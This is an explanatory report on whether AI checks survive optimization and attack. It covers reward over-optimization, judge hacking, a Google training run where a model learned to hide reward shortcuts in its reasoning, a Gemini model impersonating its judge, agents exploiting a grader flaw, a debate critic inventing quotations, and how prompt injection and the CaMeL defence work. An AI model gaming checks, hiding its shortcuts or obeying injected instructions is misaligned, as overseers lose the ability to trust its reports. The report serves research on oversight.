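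One critic replied that slop is what weak AI produces, so removing it means building stronger AI sooner. In his view, the main thing AI still lacks to be dangerous is the ability to understand complicated subjects correctly, and research that provides it hastens the danger as much as it helps. Others argued that time is too valuable to give up, or that researchers should keep such ideas secret until shortly before they are needed.

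Demski accepts that his approach would speed up AI. He compares it to giving a reckless teenager magic shoes that make him run faster but also improve his reactions and judgment. The shoes might bring him to a cliff sooner, but they could also help him stop at the edge. He also argues that slop is not the same as weakness. A sloppy model can be excellent at everything people can easily test and then fail suddenly just beyond that, so people trust it where they shouldn't.

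Later evidence partly supports that distinction. Models have become excellent at proofs that a program can check, so Demski's complaint about mathematics is largely out of date. On *TASTE*, where nobody can check the answer quickly, most models did little better than chance at choosing between safety research proposals. But this doesn't settle the argument with his critics, because it doesn't show that anyone can improve such judgment without also bringing dangerous abilities closer.

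### Compared with a model wrapped in tools

The standard practice today is to leave the general model unchanged and surround it with tools, tests and other programs. LawZero's *your ai sounds confident doesnt mean its right* calls these fixes "mere patches" on a system designed to sound convincing.

Patches can work very well when checking takes little effort, though. *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon et al., 2026) describes a Google research agent that worked on 107 problems from recent AI papers and beat the best published human result on 86. An audit of every paper it wrote reran the code to confirm the reported numbers, compared the described method with the program, and looked up the citations. None of the 1,814 references was invented.

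*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger experiment, in which 936 agents wrote and reviewed studies for 12 weeks. Most of the studies were about small language models, so agents could check the results by running code. The agents kept a ledger that linked 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Maier concludes that agents are reliable checkers when they run the code but have few new ideas.

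Both examples come from computing, where a test may take seconds. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that biomedical tests are slow and expensive and give only partial answers. A wrapper has little test feedback to use there, and a calibrated Predictor would be more useful, if it worked.

The table judges the designs by the three conditions of sobriety.

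| Design | What can block an output? | What does the check respond to? | What happens if it fails? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientist AI | A guardrail, if it expects harm | The evidence, if the factual mode works as intended | The system withholds the answer |
| Guaranteed Safe AI | A gatekeeper, if there is no proof | The world model and the specification | A simple backup plan takes over |
| LeCun's architecture | Nothing, unless designers add a limit | The predicted cost | The system takes the least costly action |
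| Demski's layers | Not specified | The standard of truth used in training | Not specified |
| General model with tools | Whatever the developers enforce | Tests, documents or proofs | Depends on the developers |

Guaranteed Safe AI comes closest to meeting all three conditions, but only where someone can write an adequate world model. Scientist AI covers far more subjects, but its guardrail blocks harmful answers, not false ones, so the system relies on the Predictor's probabilities to indicate doubt. That is enough if the Predictor is well calibrated. If it isn't, a false statement given a probability of 99% would reach the user unless the guardrail blocked it as harmful.

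The difference between a new architecture and a patched model is also smaller than it looks. LawZero's first product would be a wrapper around other companies' models, and the gatekeeper in Guaranteed Safe AI is also a wrapper. LawZero would change how the checker is trained. It could test that change without replacing the generator, by comparing its guardrail with an ordinary language model on the same proposed actions.

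## Does a check still work when a model is trained against it or attacked?

Developers usually measure a judge's accuracy on answers that nobody wrote or selected in order to pass. The measured accuracy may not hold when a system releases the answers the judge scores highest, when training rewards a model for high scores, or when an outsider writes text to get past the judge.

### Picking the highest score

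Suppose half of the legal assistant's drafts are right, 49% contain an obvious mistake, and 1% contain a mistake that the judge overrates. The judge scores the right drafts 8 out of 10, the obviously mistaken ones 3 and the overrated ones 9. If it accepts every draft that scores above 5, its verdict is correct for 99% of drafts.

Now the assistant writes n drafts and the system releases the one with the highest score. That draft is right only if the batch contains at least one right draft and no overrated ones. The probability of this is 0.99ⁿ − 0.49ⁿ.

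| Drafts written | Chance that the released draft is right |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 5 | 92% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 500 | 0.7% |

Having the judge choose from a few drafts helps a great deal. But a large batch almost always contains a draft that the same judge overrates, and the judge picks it. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that the result of selection depends on the judge's accuracy among the highest-scoring answers, and in this example every answer with the top score is wrong.

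Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a similar problem in a small model that wrote 16 programs for each of 120 coding problems and then judged them. The share of randomly picked programs that the model approved was 20 percentage points higher than the share that passed the real tests. For the programs it rated highest out of each 16, the gap was 59 points. Those programs passed the real tests 29% of the time, compared with 27% for random picks.

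### Training against a judge

Reinforcement learning applies the same pressure gradually, by making highly scored responses more likely. Researchers call it reward over-optimization when the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls.

*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes the best-known early study, in which Gao and colleagues trained models against one reward model and compared its scores with those of a second one held out of training. The gap between the two scores measured how far a model had exploited quirks of the first reward model, and it grew with more training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slowed that growth but helped less each time. In one such quirk, described in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), a reward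 model overrated responses that contained apologies, and the model in training exploited this until the training collapsed.

The same thing happens when the judge is a language model. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained small models on school maths problems, using judges that saw each solution but not the correct answer. The table shows results for a half-billion-parameter model before and after 150 training steps.

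| Judge | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were right |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, 1 billion parameters | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 60% → 88% | 33% → 30% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |

When Wang rewarded this model for true answers instead, its accuracy ended at 32%. So the judges seem to have caused the fall to 2%, but they may not explain why the model failed to improve. A larger model gained about five points when rewarded for true answers, and had no detectable gain when rewarded by any of the judges.

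Better judges were fooled less, but even the best one in the table accepted some plain mistakes. In one problem, three children draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. A model in training worked out all three numbers correctly but added them up to 31 instead of 41, and the judge accepted the answer.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a similar failure in a legal reasoning model. As the model's reward rose, its answers grew longer and used more citations and legal jargon. Of its answers to 320 test questions, 141 went from right to wrong and only 4 improved.

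How bad this can get depends on how often the model is right to begin with. If a share p of its answers is right, and the judge accepts a share a of the right ones and a share b of the wrong ones, the judge's pass rate exceeds the true accuracy by

(1 − p)b − p(1 − a)

The gap between a model's pass rate and its accuracy can't be larger than the share of its answers that are wrong. Zhou trained a model on its own verdicts while it answered maths problems without any written reasoning, which kept its accuracy at about 20%. Its pass rate rose from 72% to 94%, a gap of about 74 points out of a possible 80. When the model could reason first, it got about 84% right, and the gap was only 9 points. The danger is therefore greatest on tasks that a model usually fails, which are also the tasks where developers most need a judge.

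Training against an imperfect judge can still be useful if the model is allowed to abstain. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), making a judge stricter cut one model's wrong answers to factual questions from 31% to 2%, but the model also refused more questions.

### Google's training accident

A model's written reasoning can also serve as a check, because it sometimes reveals that the model has taken a shortcut to the reward instead of doing the task properly. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google that accidentally penalized this reasoning for showing shortcuts.

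Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. The fall in discussion alone would have wrongly suggested that the penalty was working. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts rose by 26% too, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, the number of unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to about 46.

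The model could avoid the penalty by not taking shortcuts or by not writing about them, and it apparently learned not to write about them. In a similar run where the penalty did not take the reasoning into account, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which suggests that penalizing the reasoning caused the model in the first run to stop mentioning them.

This was one small run, not part of any production model, and Google analysed it afterwards. It is still good evidence against using this check as a training signal. A reader of the reasoning would have missed about one shortcut in nine before the penalty took effect and more than one in three by the end. Google's policy is not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Developers can still read the reasoning, and if it shows that a task rewards cheating, they can fix the task.

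### Which checks can text persuade?

A learned judge reads the answer it is judging, so the answer can sway it without being correct. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The model learned to use authoritative language and to add comments impersonating the judge, which appeared in about 90% of its responses by 30% of the way through training. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

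Telling the judge to be stricter may not help, because the instructions are only more text in its input. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic optimizer found, without any hints, that a judge was sensitive to certain keywords. Several rounds of refining the judge's instructions did not solve the problem.

The kernel of a proof assistant does not have this weakness, because it applies fixed rules to each step and a comment saying that the proof is obviously correct has no effect on them. Training a model against the kernel can therefore only make the model better at producing valid proofs, though they may prove the wrong statement. The programs around the kernel can also fail. *Import AI 472* (Clark, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents worked on 71 formal maths problems. After they had properly solved 37, one agent found a flaw in the automatic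 grader, and within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34.

*Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) notes that rule-based maths checkers can reject a right answer in an unfamiliar format, while learned checkers may accept wrong answers, a weakness that a model can exploit. For a system that must withhold falsehoods, rejecting a right answer is usually the safer error.

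### Prompt injection

An attacker who can get a model to read their text doesn't need access to its training. In a prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions into a web page, email or document that an AI system will process. The user's request and the document reach the model as one sequence of tokens, and nothing in that sequence reliably separates commands from material to read. A learned judge that reads the same document is exposed to the same instructions.

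Developers can train models to ignore such instructions, with mixed success. According to 字母榜's *谷歌推出了个“做题家”* (2026), attacks in a test by the security company Gray Swan succeeded 0.7% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 8.5% of the time against OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Even at 0.7%, an attacker who tries 100 times has about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

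CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, keeps untrusted text away from the part of the system that decides what to do. Suppose a lawyer asks the assistant to send her client the offer in the latest letter about *Smith v. Jones*. A planning model sees only her request, and writes a short program:

```
letter = latest_letter("Smith v. Jones")
offer  = reader("What settlement does this letter offer?", letter)
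send_email(to=client, body=offer)
```

A second model, the reader, then processes the letter. It has no tools and can only return a value. An ordinary program called an interpreter runs the three lines. It tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces a security policy before every action (*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, 2025).

If the letter contains instructions to send the case file to a stranger, they may mislead the reader, but the program has no line that sends the file. If the plan had taken the recipient's address from the letter, the policy could block the email until the lawyer approved it. The interpreter can therefore block actions regardless of the letter's wording. It doesn't verify the offer, though, so the system would need another check in case the letter causes the reader to return a false figure.

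### What separation costs

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) describes the drop in completed tasks under CaMeL as "comparatively modest" on AgentDojo, a standard test of prompt injection. The drop looks larger in two other studies, though both come from the makers of rival defences.

*CapLite* (2026) tested several defences on 15 small models. CaMeL let through 20 of 13,935 attacks, and the rival design, CapLite, let through none. The models completed roughly 29% of tasks with either design, but CapLite cost less than a fifth as much. With three looser defences, the models completed between 35% and 41% of tasks under attack, but 214, 435 and 676 attacks got through.

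*ActGuard* (2026) reports that on another test, AgentDyn, CaMeL stopped every attack but completed none of the tasks under attack. An undefended agent completed 35% of those tasks, but 51% of the attacks succeeded.

Such failures probably happen because CaMeL's planner has to write its program before the documents are opened. This works for forwarding an offer, but not for a request like "deal with whatever the court asks for in this letter", where the right action depends on the letter. The survey *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) finds that most defences can't support such tasks. A designer could let the letter influence the plan and ask a person to approve the result, but then the agent would no longer work on its own.

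CaMeL also uses more computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied it to agents that operate a computer through its screen. On 17 tasks, the models generated about 35 times as much text as they did without a defence.

### Holding a check back and combining several

If developers keep one check out of training, they can at least detect over-optimization. Gao and colleagues' second reward model was such a check, as were the answer keys in Zhou's and Wang's experiments. This works only if the held-out check doesn't influence which model developers choose. A company that trains 50 versions and releases the one with the best held-out score is optimizing against that check too, though less strongly than training would.

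The check must also make different mistakes from the one used in training. Zhou rewarded a model only when judges from three different model families all accepted its answer. A fourth judge, not used in training, went from accepting 56% of the wrong answers to 85%.

Combining judges has the same limitation. After Zhou had trained a model on its own verdicts alone, judges from the three families accepted 91%, 57% and 92% of its wrong answers. They jointly accepted 55%, compared with about 47% if their mistakes had been independent. The joint rate was high mostly because each judge had become so easy to fool, and the overlap between their mistakes raised it further. When all three judges provided the reward, they jointly accepted 73% of the wrong answers.

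According to Zhou, the judges all respond to how plausible an answer looks, so an answer that becomes more plausible fools them all. A better combination would use checks, such as a database lookup, a calculation and a judge, that respond to different things.

### Making the judge answer first

Another defence is to make the judge write down its own answer before comparing it with the one it is assessing. Zhou asked a judge to solve the problem again and then assess the answer it had been shown, and it still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the same judge had to write down its own answer first, it accepted only 1.2%, although the shown answer was still in view.

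A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only when it makes the same mistake itself, so it can't accept wrong answers more often than it gets those problems wrong. This judge solved about 93% of the problems, which put the limit at about 7%. The first version's rate of 72% was far above that, so it was not working independently. When Zhou used independent solutions as the training reward, the judge accepted none of roughly 380 wrong answers.

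The method requires a judge that can solve the problem and an answer that a program can compare exactly. On the coding problems, it helped larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because most of that judge's own solutions were wrong. So it is of little use for supervising a model much more capable than the judge.

### Questioning a stronger model

A weaker judge may be able to follow an argument about an answer it couldn't have found itself. In the debate method that Kenton and colleagues tested, one copy of the model proposes a solution and another criticizes it. The judge votes eight times. If it votes for the solution six times, the proposer receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25, so the critic gains by exposing mistakes.

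Without a critic, the model's accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then declined while its reward kept rising. With a critic, accuracy reached 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Rewarding the model for correct answers gave 77.3%. The critic's stability matters more than its small two-point gain, because developers without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

The critic can also exploit the judge. In early experiments it won almost every debate by writing at length, so the researchers limited it to 50–150 words. When the researchers weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely accused the other side of misreading the problem. Letting the solution's author reply improved the judge's decisions. All the experiments used maths problems, and the researchers caution that persuasive falsehoods may be much harder to expose in subjects without clear answers.

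Interactive proofs, an idea from theoretical computer science, offer a firmer guarantee. A powerful prover makes a claim, and a weaker verifier asks questions designed so that any false claim has a known chance of failing, whatever the prover does. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies the idea to people who question language models.

One of their examples is Freivalds' test, which checks the product of two matrices (tables of numbers). Suppose a model outputs C as the product of A and B. The verifier picks a random list r of 0s and 1s, multiplies B by r, multiplies A by the result, and compares this with C times r. If C is wrong anywhere, at least half of the possible lists expose the error.

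For example, if A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8), the product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose the model gives 51 instead of 50. With r = (0, 1), B times r is (6, 8), and A times that is (22, 50). The model's table times r is (22, 51), so the claim fails the check. The list (1, 1) also exposes the error, but (1, 0) and (0, 0) don't.

A wrong table has at most a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing ten such tests. For tables with 1,000 rows and columns, each test takes a few million steps, while multiplying the tables the ordinary way takes about a billion. Training a model to pass doesn't weaken the guarantee, because the model has to commit to its answer C before the verifier picks the random vector r.

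Other claims are harder to test this way. Zhang and colleagues also consider a conference schedule that someone checks by picking requirements at random. If the schedule violates only one of 200 requirements, a single check will miss the violation 99.5% of the time. People also make mistakes while checking, so each extra check, like each rereading of a proof, gives a true claim another chance to be wrongly rejected.

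Zhang and colleagues also had one language model, the verifier, question another on two sets of difficult exam questions. For some pairs of models, but not others, the answers that the verifier accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest. Their guarantee requires a known limit on how often a false claim passes each check, and nobody has such a limit for when a language model checks an exam answer.
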